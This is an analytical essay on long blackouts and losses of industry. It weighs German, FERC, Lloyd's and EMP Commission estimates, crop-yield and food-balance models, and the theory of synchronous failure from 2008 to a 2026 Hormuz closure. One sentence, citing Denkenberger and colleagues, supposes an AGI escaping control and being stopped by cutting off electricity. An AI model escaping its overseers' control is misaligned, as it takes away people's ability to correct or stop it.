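*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study by the German parliament's technology assessment office, gives an unusually detailed account of a blackout lasting at least two weeks. Some of the background work assumed about six weeks, according to *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*, a summary by EBP, one of the contractors.

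Digital landline phones stop working immediately, and then the local exchanges fail. Mobile phones still have charge, but within minutes a surge of calls overloads most of the network, and the masts have little backup power. Electric trains stop with passengers inside, some of them underground. Cars block junctions and tunnels, delaying ambulances and fire engines.

The emergency services soon have trouble with their radios. When the study appeared, Germany was replacing their analogue network with a digital one. The change made the services more vulnerable to a blackout, because the new base stations had only two hours of backup power, while the old relay stations had four to eight.

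Water runs short within hours, because most storage and backup power can cover only a brief interruption. Gravity still brings some water to low-lying districts, but higher ones may get none. People cannot flush their toilets, and firefighters have less water just as households start cooking and lighting their homes with open flames.

After about 24 hours, far fewer cars are on the roads because most petrol stations cannot pump fuel. Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies are closed. Hospitals run a reduced service on generators and receive patients from nursing homes and dialysis centres. Many livestock farms run out of generator fuel at about this time. Pigs and poultry kept in groups of several thousand may then die within hours, because staff cannot supply enough food, water and fresh air by hand.

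Food shops empty within a few days. Customers buy more than usual, and deliveries falter because much of the stock in warehouses is chilled or frozen and few warehouses can power themselves for longer than two days. The federal government's main communication networks can run on generators for two to three days. Banks can still settle payments with one another, but many branches close after a few days and the public runs short of cash.

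By the end of the first week, regional medical services can no longer cope without outside help. Insulin, blood products and dialysis fluids are scarce, and hospitals are struggling to treat patients from all the facilities that have closed. Petermann and colleagues expect a disaster by then at the latest.

They are much less certain about public order. They expect anger when people cannot pay for food, and think some people would become more aggressive while others would help one another. They also call many common assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious. Yet they warn in their summary that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They make a good case that the affected region could not supply itself, but this does not show that its people would stop cooperating or that its government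 would dissolve.

Germany would still have fuel and grain in this scenario. The law requires large petroleum reserves, mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill lorries by gravity. The state also keeps food reserves, and the country has 5,200 emergency wells. Distribution would be difficult because officials, depot staff and drivers could not easily phone one another to find out which hospital's generator was about to stop. Losing communications early could therefore cause local shortages even if national stocks were sufficient.

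The proposed remedies mostly keep supplies and power close to where people need them. Petermann and colleagues suggest generators at selected petrol stations, one disaster-ready food shop for every 10,000 people, and small local grids that could keep running by themselves.

In January 2026, arson caused a five-day blackout affecting 45,000 households in Berlin, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*. The blackout lasted longer than many of the backups in the German study would. But most of the city still had power, so residents could travel to a working shop or hospital, and emergency crews could bring in fuel. This makes it a poor test of the study's later stages, which depend on a whole region losing power.

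The German government's risk analysis of January 2025 describes the country's grid as among the safest and most stable in the world, Euronews reported. That assessment concerns how likely a failure is, so it does not contradict the 2011 study of the consequences.

### Nine substations and 18 months

The best-known American worst case comes from an unpublished analysis by FERC, the federal energy regulator, which The Wall Street Journal reported on in March 2014. FERC had modelled how power would flow if certain substations, where transformers change the voltage between lines, stopped working. It found that losing nine of them, out of some 55,000, on a very hot day could start a cascade that blacked out the whole country.

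The Journal wrote that such a blackout could last weeks or months. The 18-month figure came from an internal FERC memo, which assumed that attackers would also destroy a transformer factory. The memo gave 18 months as a minimum, but people often quote it as the upper limit for losing the substations alone.

A power-flow model can show how a collapse begins, but the length of the blackout would depend heavily on transformers. The largest weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build many of them for a particular site. *What if America Went Completely Dark?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) summarizes an article by the journalist Christopher Cox, who compares these ageing, hand-built machines to Fabergé eggs.

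Replacements now take longer to get. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2014 that a large transformer usually took 5 to 16 months from order to delivery. By 2024, the advisory council put the wait at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. Ordinary waits are now often longer than the memo's 18 months.

But the wait for a new transformer is not the same as the length of a blackout, for several reasons:

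- Much of the wait is a queue for factory space, and a government could move urgent orders to the front.
- Utilities keep some spares and can move transformers from less important sites. In a 2012 test, a Texas utility received, installed and switched on an emergency transformer in less than a week.
- A damaged grid can often deliver some power, which operators can ration. Ukraine has done this after losing far more equipment than nine substations contain.

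In 2013, snipers disabled a Silicon Valley substation for nearly a month by shooting at its transformers, but operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power around it. They would have had far fewer alternative routes if eight other critical sites had failed on the same day.

The FERC analysis is therefore good evidence that a small number of losses could start a huge blackout, but weak evidence that the entire country would stay dark for 18 months. More plausibly, much of the country would get some power back within days or weeks, while the worst-damaged areas would have rationing for many months.

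Recovery depends on restarting the grid before supplies run out. Fitzgerald quotes Cox's warning that many utilities need fossil fuel for a black start (a restart without outside power), so the chance of success would shrink as stocks fell. In a 2010 report that Cox quotes, the Energy Department and NERC expected food, water and fuel supplies to deteriorate within days. Crews themselves need fuel, phones and food, and a failed first attempt at a restart could make the next one harder.

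### A blackout costing $243 billion or more

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies described a scenario in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power. Malicious software makes 50 large generators damage themselves. Power returns to some areas within a day, but to others only after weeks. Estimated losses range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

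Johansmeyer objects that history does not support such losses. The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada cost less than $10 billion. The Lloyd's scenario affects fewer than twice as many people but costs at least 24 times as much.

The Lloyd's blackout lasts longer than the 2003 one, which could account for much of the lower Lloyd's figure, $243 billion. If the 2003 blackout cost $10 billion and all 50 million people were without power for 29 hours, it cost about $6.90 per person per hour. At that rate, 93 million people would lose $243 billion in about 16 days and $1 trillion in about 65 days. But many people in the scenario get power back long before 16 days, so its cost per person per hour must also be higher than in 2003.

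It is reasonable to assume that a long blackout costs more per hour than a short one. A factory can make up one lost day with overtime, but not several lost weeks, and food and fuel stocks run down. The Texas outages of 2021 support this assumption. By the low estimate, they cost $80 billion, or more than $17,000 for each of the roughly 4.5 million people who lost power, compared with about $2,600 per person in the cheapest Lloyd's scenario. Even if the 4.5 million were households of three rather than individuals, the Texas cost per person would still be more than twice as high. The comparison is rough because the cold itself caused some of the losses, for example by bursting pipes, but it shows that the 2003 blackout is a poor guide to the cost of a longer and more damaging outage.

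Johansmeyer's doubts about whether the attack could happen are better supported. American researchers wrecked one diesel generator with remote commands in a 2007 test, but no known cyberattack has destroyed dozens of large ones. His criticism also applies more strongly to a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, in which cyberattacks on the financial system cost $3.5 trillion, more than 80 times as much as any past cyber event. The 2015 estimate of $243 billion is plausible if the generators are destroyed, but the $1 trillion estimate requires much stronger assumptions about how long the power stays off or how far the damage spreads.

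### What the plans leave out

Most official plans assume that help can come from somewhere unaffected. In the German study, food, medicine and troops come from regions that still have power, and Germany can call on European partners. The British scenario covers only one country. The American council assumes that mutual aid runs out, but it still relies on a functioning federal government and on undamaged parts of the country.

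Blackouts can cross borders. Euronews noted that several Balkan countries lost power for hours during a heatwave in 2024. But national planners have little reason to write a scenario in which half of Europe or most of the world fails together, because they are responsible for their own territory and cannot direct foreign factories or crews. The omission matters most for transformers. One country can pay to have its order filled first, but if ten countries needed transformers at once, most would have to wait.

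The British register entry and the German study also don't list AI as a cause, though a faulty AI system could count as a technical failure. Much of the emergency response would be the same either way, since a hospital needs diesel whatever stopped the grid. The cause matters more if it is still active during the restart. Engineers who rely on a faulty AI tool to decide which lines to reconnect could bring the grid down again, and several countries could have the same problem at once if they used the same tool.

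Grid planners already face a more immediate problem from the electricity that data centres use. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres cut their demand by 3 GW within seconds on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. NERC had investigated a similar loss of about 1.5 GW in Virginia in 2024. A power line fault there caused several brief drops in voltage, which led protective equipment at about 60 data centres to switch them to backup power. A large enough loss of demand could make generators disconnect too, as high voltage did in Spain.

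The Virginia event was a common-mode failure because many separate buildings reacted to the same disturbance in the same way. AI did not decide to disconnect them, and the grid survived. But growing use of AI is adding more of these large loads. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that NERC has issued an alert requiring action on them.

Utilities could also rehearse a failure of AI in the control room. The next GridEx is due in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. Its organizers could have one forecasting tool give many companies the same wrong forecast, then measure how long staff take to notice and whether they can run the grid without the tool.

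## Estimates of a year without electricity

The best-known forecast about a very long blackout is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from members of the EMP Commission, a panel that Congress set up to study the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. They gave the figure in hearings, but neither they nor its later defenders have presented a calculation to support it.

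### Where the 90% figure came from

At a House hearing in July 2004, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett suggested that going back a century in technology might shrink the population by two-thirds. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, replied that the country had almost ten times fewer people in the late 19th century. In March 2005 Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an EMP attack might kill 90% of Americans, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), an article by three of the claim's defenders. Ninety percent would have been over 260 million people. Wood also said the commission estimated that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more".

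The House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) contains the transcript of the exchange that people usually cite, which took place in July 2008. Bartlett described William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before publication. In it, an EMP attack leaves 90% of Americans dead after a year and only 25,000 people alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham reasoned that 10% of the population would be 30 million people, about as many as a basically rural economy could support.

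Critics have said that the figure came from the novel. Peter Pry, the commission's chief of staff, called this completely false in *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (Washington Examiner, 2017). He is probably right about the origin, since Wood's 2005 remark came four years before the novel was published. But Pry's evidence was Graham's 2008 answer to a question about the novel.

Defenders of the 90% figure attributed it to more official sources over time. In 2014 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, attributed it to "other experts", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* A year later, Woolsey (2015), in *Senate Testimony*, attributed it to the commission. Pry (2021), in *Blackout Warfare*, writes that the commission "estimates" it, but his footnote cites the hearings and the article he wrote with Graham and Woolsey. The commission's own 2017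 report was vaguer, warning of the death of "a large fraction of the American people".

### The argument from history

Graham, Woolsey and Pry base their argument on how many people the country supported before it had a national grid. The United States had 50 million people in 1882, 85% fewer than in 2019, and 110 million in 1922, two-thirds fewer. They add that Americans could not simply return to the life of 1882, because the horses, mules and coal-fired machinery of that time are gone. Wood told Congress that about 70% of the population had once worked on farms, compared with 3% in 2004. If diesel also stopped flowing, farmers would miss the harvest and people would starve the following winter.

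Graham also pointed out that after a nuclear explosion in one city, the rest of the country could send help, whereas an EMP could affect too large an area for that. The commission's 2008 report, quoted in The National Interest, warned that people can die after three to four days without water, and that many would drink from contaminated rivers and ponds.

These are good reasons to expect a very high death toll, but they don't support any particular percentage. The historical comparison assumes that the population of 1882 was as large as the technology of the time could feed, but American farmers were exporting large amounts of wheat and the population was still growing quickly. The result also depends heavily on the year chosen. The census counted about 63 million people in 1890, a little over a fifth of the 2004 population. Wood would have had to go back to about 1860 to find a population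 a tenth the size of the one in 2004.

### A model of losing industry worldwide

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues considered a larger disaster, the loss of electricity and industry across much or all of the world. They asked whether preparing for it would do more good per dollar than research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do every task at least as well as people. They did not estimate deaths.

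The estimates cover two sizes of disaster. The smaller, a loss of a tenth of world industry, might follow a solar storm, a single electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a coordinated attack, a conventional world war, a loss of the internet, or a pandemic that stopped trade. The larger, a near-total loss, would require events such as several EMPs, an extreme solar storm, a global cyberattack, or a pandemic so deadly that workers stayed away from power stations.

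They knew of no published probabilities for most of these triggers, so the inputs are largely personal judgments. Denkenberger supplied much of Model 1 and Sandberg supplied Model 2. The table gives their average values.

| Assumption | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of world industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Yearly chance of a near-total loss | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Humanity's long-term potential lost after a near-total loss | 16% | 7% |
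| Share of that harm that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost of preparation | $30 million | $50 million |

At these yearly rates, the chance of a near-total loss within a century would be about 26% in Model 1 and 9% in Model 2.

The 16% comes from a poll at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. After a presentation, audience members chose one of four ranges for the share of humanity's long-term potential that such a disaster would destroy. Half chose the highest range, 10% to 100%, which the model recorded as 30%. Some of the audience knew the field of existential risk well, but the poll was not a survey of engineers, farmers or grid operators.

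The benefit of preparing for a near-total loss is roughly the product of the yearly probability, the years of protection, the long-term harm and the share of that harm prevented. With the average values, Model 1 gives 0.003 × 25 × 0.16 × 0.40, or about 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential. Model 2 gives about 0.004%, less than a hundredth as much. Most of the gap comes from the models' different estimates of how much harm preparation would prevent.

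Despite this gap, both models give about 99% confidence that the first dollars spent on preparation would do more good than further AGI safety research. For the last dollars of the full budget, the confidence falls to 88% in Model 1 and 50% in Model 2. The first result depends heavily on how little had already been spent on preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that less than $100,000 had gone directly into it, compared with an assumed $3 billion for AGI safety, and both models assume that each additional dollar does less good as total spending grows. They could reverse the first result only by setting seven inputs of Model 1, or four of Model 2, to pessimistic values at the same time. They also acknowledge that errors in the models would probably lower the confidence. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, a charity that works on this kind of preparation, so he had an interest in the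 answer.

About $5 million of the budget would pay for a shortwave radio network of ten stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers with printers and backup power. 80% of the world's population would then be within about 40 kilometres of a receiver that could print instructions on finding clean water, making hand tools and moving food.

### Crop yields without industry

Farms would still produce food without industrial supplies, but much less. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much yields would fall for corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers divided the world's cropland into small cells and measured how yields varied with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then used these relationships to predict yields with reduced industrial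 inputs.

In the first year, farmers still have diesel and about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, but powered irrigation pumps stop. From the second year, they have no fuel or industrial chemicals and rely on cattle for pulling power and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
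| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Average crop yields fall most in North America and Oceania, by almost 48% in later years, though parts of central Europe could lose 75%. The loss in Africa is smaller, about 26%, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

The model compares different places as they are today, rather than following farms that suddenly lose their supplies. This method can mislead. For example, rice yields appear to rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect reflects poor data. They also had to leave out seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge. Most corn farmers buy hybrid seed each year, and saved seed might do poorly. The true losses would probably be larger, and an earlier estimate based on pre-industrial yields was 60%.

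The percentages also apply only to land that farmers manage to plant and harvest. The model assumes one working animal for every five hectares. The United States harvests about 120 million hectares of crops, so it would need 24 million working animals. It has more than 80 million cattle, but almost none have pulled a plough.

### A simple food balance

The table roughly estimates whether lower yields alone would cause famine. It applies the yield reductions from Moersdorf and colleagues to recent harvests, in round numbers, and assumes that people eat the grain and soybeans that now feed animals or become fuel. For comparison, planners of emergency food aid usually allow 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day.

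| Kcal per person per day | World, four crops | United States, corn, soybeans and wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 3,600 | 16,500 |
| First year | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Later years | 2,000 | 8,800 |
| Needed | 2,100 | 2,100 |

The United States grows so much animal feed that even at half the normal yield it would have about four times the calories it needs. This surplus is the main weakness of the argument from the population of 1882. The world as a whole has a much smaller margin. If other crops added 700 kcal, the later-year total would be 2,700 kcal, and the world would fall short if it lost more than 22% of that between the field and the table. Countries that import most of their food would run short much sooner if trade stopped.

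Stored food would delay shortages. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that global food reserves would last four to seven months. The United States has a larger supply. In early September, before the main corn harvest, it typically holds around 40 million tonnes of corn and 50 million tonnes of wheat, enough to feed its population for about 14 months. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also projects that large US reserves would delay shortages, though in a scenario where industry still works.

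But most of the grain is in farm bins and elevators in the Midwest, while the commission estimates that an average city has about three days of food. Meat, milk and vegetables would spoil without refrigeration. Dry grain would keep, but mould, rats and leaking bins would destroy some of it, and people would need to grind and cook the rest.

Moving the grain would take little fuel. A daily ration of 0.6 kilograms per person comes to about 204,000 tonnes of grain, or 8,200 large lorry loads. If each lorry drove 1,000 miles and back, the fleet would burn about 60,000 barrels of diesel a day, less than 2% of normal American use. The country usually stores more than 100 million barrels of diesel, although farms, hospitals and water pumps would also need some of it.

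The lorries would also have to work. In 2008 Graham agreed with Bartlett that after a strong EMP most people could travel only on foot. But the commission's report that year described tests in which most cars and lorries kept running, and most of those that stalled could restart. The tests did not reach the field strength of the "super-EMP" weapons that Bartlett had in mind.

Distribution therefore decides whether the first year brings hardship or famine. The country would have the food and probably the fuel, but officials would need to find both, get the diesel out of its tanks without mains power, and tell drivers where to go without working phones. From the second year, planting and harvesting would matter as much as distribution. The next table shows how distribution and farming combine in the United States, starting from 8,800 kcal and assuming equal shares.

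| Cropland planted and harvested | Harvest that reaches people | Kcal per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 6,200 |
| Half | 50% | 2,200 |
| A quarter | 50% | 1,100 |
| 15% | 16% | 210 |

In the second row, people have just enough food to live on, and in the third there is a severe famine. Only the last row, with a tenth of the calories needed, resembles the 90% claim. That scenario requires farming and transport to fail almost completely, with no repairs and no food from abroad, which is possible but is an extreme assumption rather than the expected result of losing the grid. The balance excludes deaths from dirty water, cold or missing medicine, so it is not enough to estimate a total death toll. Tens of millions of deaths would be plausible if distribution failed for several months.

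### What could cause so large a loss

Solar storms are the most likely natural cause. They induce currents in long power lines, which can overheat transformers. Estimates of their frequency vary widely. Graham, Woolsey and Pry give a 12% chance per decade of a solar catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate equivalent to about 0.3% per decade for a storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the strongest on record. Another study puts such storms less than a century apart. The damage is also uncertain. A storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks* considers a storm like that of 1859 unlikely to cause a global loss of infrastructure directly, but says it could cause widespread temporary outages.

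A nuclear explosion at high altitude is a more plausible way to lose a whole country's grid. Graham's main technical point was that an EMP could destroy the protective devices that normally disconnect equipment before it burns out. Large transformers would then be exposed, and replacing them could take years. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, expects only localized damage and a quick recovery. The commission's defenders call that work "junk science" and accuse the institute of serving the industry. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005) also contains some contrary evidence from government, in which a Department of Homeland Security official testified that tests had found minimal lasting effects on the main telephone switches. No modern grid has experienced a nuclear EMP, so neither side can settle the matter.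 A worldwide loss would take several explosions, probably during a nuclear war that would do far more harm in other ways.

Pry expects an enemy to combine cyberattacks, sabotage and electromagnetic pulse (EMP), perhaps during a storm or heatwave. Such a combined attack is the most credible way a long blackout could happen without a large nuclear war, because attackers can target equipment that is hard to replace, as Russia has done in Ukraine. But even Pry thinks North Korea and Iran probably could not black out the whole United States for long with cyberattacks alone.

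An accidental software failure could black out an area as large as any of these, but the blackout would probably be much shorter if the equipment were undamaged. Graham himself explained the difference using the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, in which the protective devices worked, nothing in the power system broke, and electricity was back within two days. Sienicki and Sienicki list fallback procedures, alternative suppliers and technical expertise among the things that can keep a severe AI failure from becoming a global catastrophe.

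A software failure that left power lines and power stations undamaged would cause famine only if the power stayed off for months. This could happen if the fault returned at every restart and staff could not run the grid without the software, or if crews used up their backup fuel and lost contact with one another before they found the cause. A software failure could also wreck equipment by sending it harmful commands. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might also shut down the world's electricity deliberately to stop an AGI that had escaped control.

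Because distribution matters so much, a failure of the software that manages food deliveries could be a more direct danger than a failure of the software that runs the grid. But if the power stayed on, shops and warehouses could still arrange deliveries by phone and on paper, provided they had staff who knew how.

### Recovery over decades

Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worry more that cities and large-scale cooperation might collapse and never return. Recovery could fail because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, the future climate may be less stable than that of the past 10,000 years, and survivors might permanently lose technical knowledge. If recovery took very long, an asteroid or a supervolcano could strike before people could protect themselves. The trauma might also cause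 other lasting harm, such as a global totalitarian government.

Survivors of a collapse would not need to mine most metals again, because cities and landfills hold large amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium. They would also have modern libraries, improved crops and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible, all of which people lacked before the first industrial revolution. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that recovery would be likely even after the loss of most of the world's population. He was less confident about energy, and recommended leaving easily accessible coal in the ground, partly so that survivors could use it to industrialize again.

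Much would depend on the first year, which Moersdorf and colleagues see as a chance to build wagons and hand tools, set up communications and teach farmers older methods while tractors still have fuel. If people used the time well, engineers could also repair parts of the grid, and a region with even a little electricity could make spare parts for its neighbours. If they fought over food instead, the knowledge would survive in books but fewer people would be able to use it. No industrial society has lost its electricity for decades, so the 16% and 7% in the two models are guesses about which of these outcomes is more likely.

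## The crises of 2008 and the theory of synchronous failure

A global catastrophe could start with a single event that cuts off most of the world's electricity, but it might also start with moderate crises in several systems that happen together and make one another worse. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) set out a theory of how this could happen and illustrated it with the food, fuel and financial crises of 2008. They use the term "synchronous failure" for stresses that build up in several global systems at once and produce one joint crisis.

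### How separate crises could combine

The theory starts with three long-term trends. The world economy has become very large relative to the natural resources it uses. Links between societies now carry more goods, energy, money and information, and carry them faster. Institutions, technologies and farming methods have also become more alike. Wide use of the same few AI models would strengthen the second and third trends.

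According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, these trends favour three processes:

- In a "long fuse big bang", a stress grows slowly until a system changes suddenly. This happens when the ratio of stress to the system's capacity to cope exceeds one.
- "Simultaneous stresses" act on the same system. Sometimes either stress would be enough to overload it, and sometimes both are necessary, as an outbreak of malaria needs both a parasite and mosquitoes.
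- In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure travels through a tightly coupled network to distant parts.

Slow stresses first build up in systems that are still largely separate. Links between the systems then bring them close to their limits at about the same time. A trigger sets off a crisis in each, and the crises combine and spread. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suspect that energy supply does much to synchronize the other systems, because they all depend on it, but they call this a provisional hypothesis.

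Proponents of the theory worry most about what happens after a crisis. Earlier crises usually left some regions unharmed, and those regions could send money, goods and expertise. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, stayed within one part of the world. A crisis in a tightly connected world would leave fewer places able to help.

### The crises of 2008, link by link

Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 in June, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and banks around the world stopped trusting one another.

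Each system was already under stress. Demand for liquid fuels was growing by 1–2% a year while output from older oil fields declined, which left little spare supply. Banks had bundled risky mortgages into securities whose value few buyers could judge. Good new farmland was scarce, people were eating more meat, and many countries had reduced their grain stocks because they expected to be able to import.

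| Proposed link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Easy credit drove growth, which raised demand for oil | Strong |
| Expensive petrol led American commuters to default on mortgages | Inferred, and doubtful as the main trigger |
| Lehman's failure froze lending and cut world trade | Strong |
| The recession then brought down the price of oil | Strong |
| Expensive oil raised food prices through farm costs and biofuels | Strong on direction, less certain on size |
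| Export bans by Brazil, India, Vietnam and others raised food prices further | Strong |
| Financial speculation raised food prices | Studies disagree |
| High food prices caused riots in dozens of poor countries | Plausible, but local grievances also mattered |

The link between petrol prices and mortgages matters most because it is how the energy crisis would have helped start the financial one. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest that the joint crisis "may have begun" in distant American suburbs when petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, though they say researchers disagree on the trigger. They cite the economist James Hamilton, who found that in several cities house prices fell more where commutes were long, and foreclosures rose with distance from the centre.

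But such suburbs also had many new houses and risky loans. American house prices had been falling since 2006, and the investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008. Expensive petrol therefore probably worsened a mortgage crisis that had already begun.

The crises also partly relieved one another. The recession cut oil prices by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, which helped importers and farmers. Homer-Dixon and colleagues say the crises combined synergistically, meaning that they did more harm together than they would have done separately, but they do not measure this.

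Central banks and governments stopped the financial crisis by lending trillions of dollars and nationalizing failing banks. Farmers in the main wheat- and maize-exporting countries did much to end the food crisis by producing 25–30% more food the following year. Even so, food prices passed their 2008 level in late 2010, after drought led Russia to ban grain exports. Electricity, water and communications kept working almost everywhere throughout 2008. The events of that year are good evidence that crises can spread between systems, but not that they can cut off essential services across much of the world.

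### Whether complexity itself creates the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humanity might one day invent a technology that destroys civilization by default. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, adds that harmless inventions could also destroy civilization as they accumulate. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He does not think the risk is critical yet.

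He begins with a simple model. If a system needs all of its N components, and each component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all 100 of its components to work and each has a 1% chance of failing, the system has a 63% chance of failing. If each component has an equally reliable, independent backup, that chance drops to about 1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether backups are independent.

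Manheim gives evidence that they often are not. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Studies of several industries found that 12–13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

For fragility to end in collapse, three more conditions must hold:

1. Society has no simpler system to go back to, because it has scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills.
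2. Failures are rare enough that people build far beyond what they can maintain or replace before the first big one.
3. Failures spread from system to system or share a single cause.

The second condition implies that moderate spending on safety could make failures rarer but larger, since it lets systems grow more complex before they fail.

Manheim says his hypothesis would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that nobody needed to economize on safety, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. AI that finds software flaws could help reveal such weaknesses. He also accepts that computer networks are not generally fragile, because engineers designed them to survive faults. But the engineers planned for the faults they expected, and the Rogers outage of 2022 showed that a single unexpected error can still stop a national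 network.

He shows how fragility could grow but does not measure whether it is growing. He would expect a long run without large failures before a collapse, so such a run would not count against his hypothesis. The hypothesis is more useful as a list of conditions to check than as a forecast.

### Connecting systemic risk with global catastrophe

Research on systemic risk, such as the theory of synchronous failure, has mostly dealt with disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe, while research on global catastrophe has mostly dealt with particular hazards, such as asteroids or engineered viruses. Arnscheidt and colleagues combine the two in a framework whose four parts are hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk.

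The container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 illustrates the first three. The grounded ship was the hazard, dependence on one canal was the vulnerability, and amplification turned a local accident into billions of dollars of lost trade. Latent risk does no harm until conditions change. For example, losing an older farming method matters only when the newer one fails.

Arnscheidt and colleagues do not present the framework as a complete causal model. They write that global catastrophic risk involves "deep uncertainty", in which researchers know neither all the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. Researchers can therefore use the framework to look for neglected weaknesses, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

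A survey of experts offers some evidence on which hazards deserve that attention. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of 302 hazards catalogued by the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council could escalate into a global catastrophe. Infrastructure disruption was among the ten hazards with the highest agreement across the 254 responses used. The study does not rank the ten, so it does not show whether infrastructure failure is more or less dangerous than the other nine.

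Agreement is the share of experts answering about a hazard who thought it could escalate. All 26 who answered about international armed conflict thought it could, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods. A hazard needed only five answers to qualify, and the experts gave no probabilities. The ten also include harmful algal blooms, which few people would expect to kill hundreds of millions. AI was not in the catalogue, but the experts named it and climate change as missing drivers of risk.

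### The pandemic from 2020

Stauffer and colleagues put the death toll of COVID-19 at 6–20 million and say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. They also use a threshold of 10% of the world's population, which would be 40 to 130 times the COVID-19 toll.

The pandemic spread much as a ramifying cascade would. Air travellers carried the virus around the world within weeks, governments closed workplaces, and investors panicked in March 2020. Later, a shortage of computer chips from Asia left American dealers with too few new cars.

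The theory's first stage fits the pandemic less well, because the pandemic began with one new virus, not with slow stresses in several systems. Unlike in 2008, oil was also plentiful, so much so that the price of one American oil contract briefly fell below zero in April 2020. But the writer Nafeez Ahmed, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Homer-Dixon’s Synchronous Failure Framing*, emphasized the central role of energy when he used the theory to assess the coronavirus.

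During the Covid-19 pandemic, essential services kept running because most of their staff stayed healthy enough to work. Central banks lent heavily and governments replaced lost income. Links between countries also helped. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and in December Britain began vaccinating the public with a vaccine developed in Germany and the United States. But governments restricted exports of masks and vaccines, as others had done with grain in 2008. A virus that killed many more people of working age could have left power stations and farms without enough staff to keep running.

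### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2015 Homer-Dixon and colleagues warned that instability in the Middle East could disrupt oil markets and start a larger crisis. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, tested that warning. The Strait of Hormuz normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a third of its traded urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, according to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). The war stopped most of this traffic for much of the spring and summer.

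The disruption spread from system to system, as the theory predicts. Crude oil reached almost $145 a barrel in early April, New Energy World reported. Jet fuel prices nearly tripled and airlines flew less, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). Urea prices roughly doubled within weeks, according to IFPRI, a food policy research institute. A modelling study on the Food Security Portal found that export restrictions by other fertilizer producers would amplify the shortage, much as grain export bans did in 2008. China instead announced it would lift its urea export ban, and prices eased in May, though demand was also falling as the northern planting season ended.

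The oil shock struck a market with unusually large reserves. According to the IEA, supply had exceeded demand for 12 months, and the world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage. IEA members released a record 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. Some Gulf producers used routes that bypassed the strait, and exporters elsewhere shipped more, according to Modern Power Systems.

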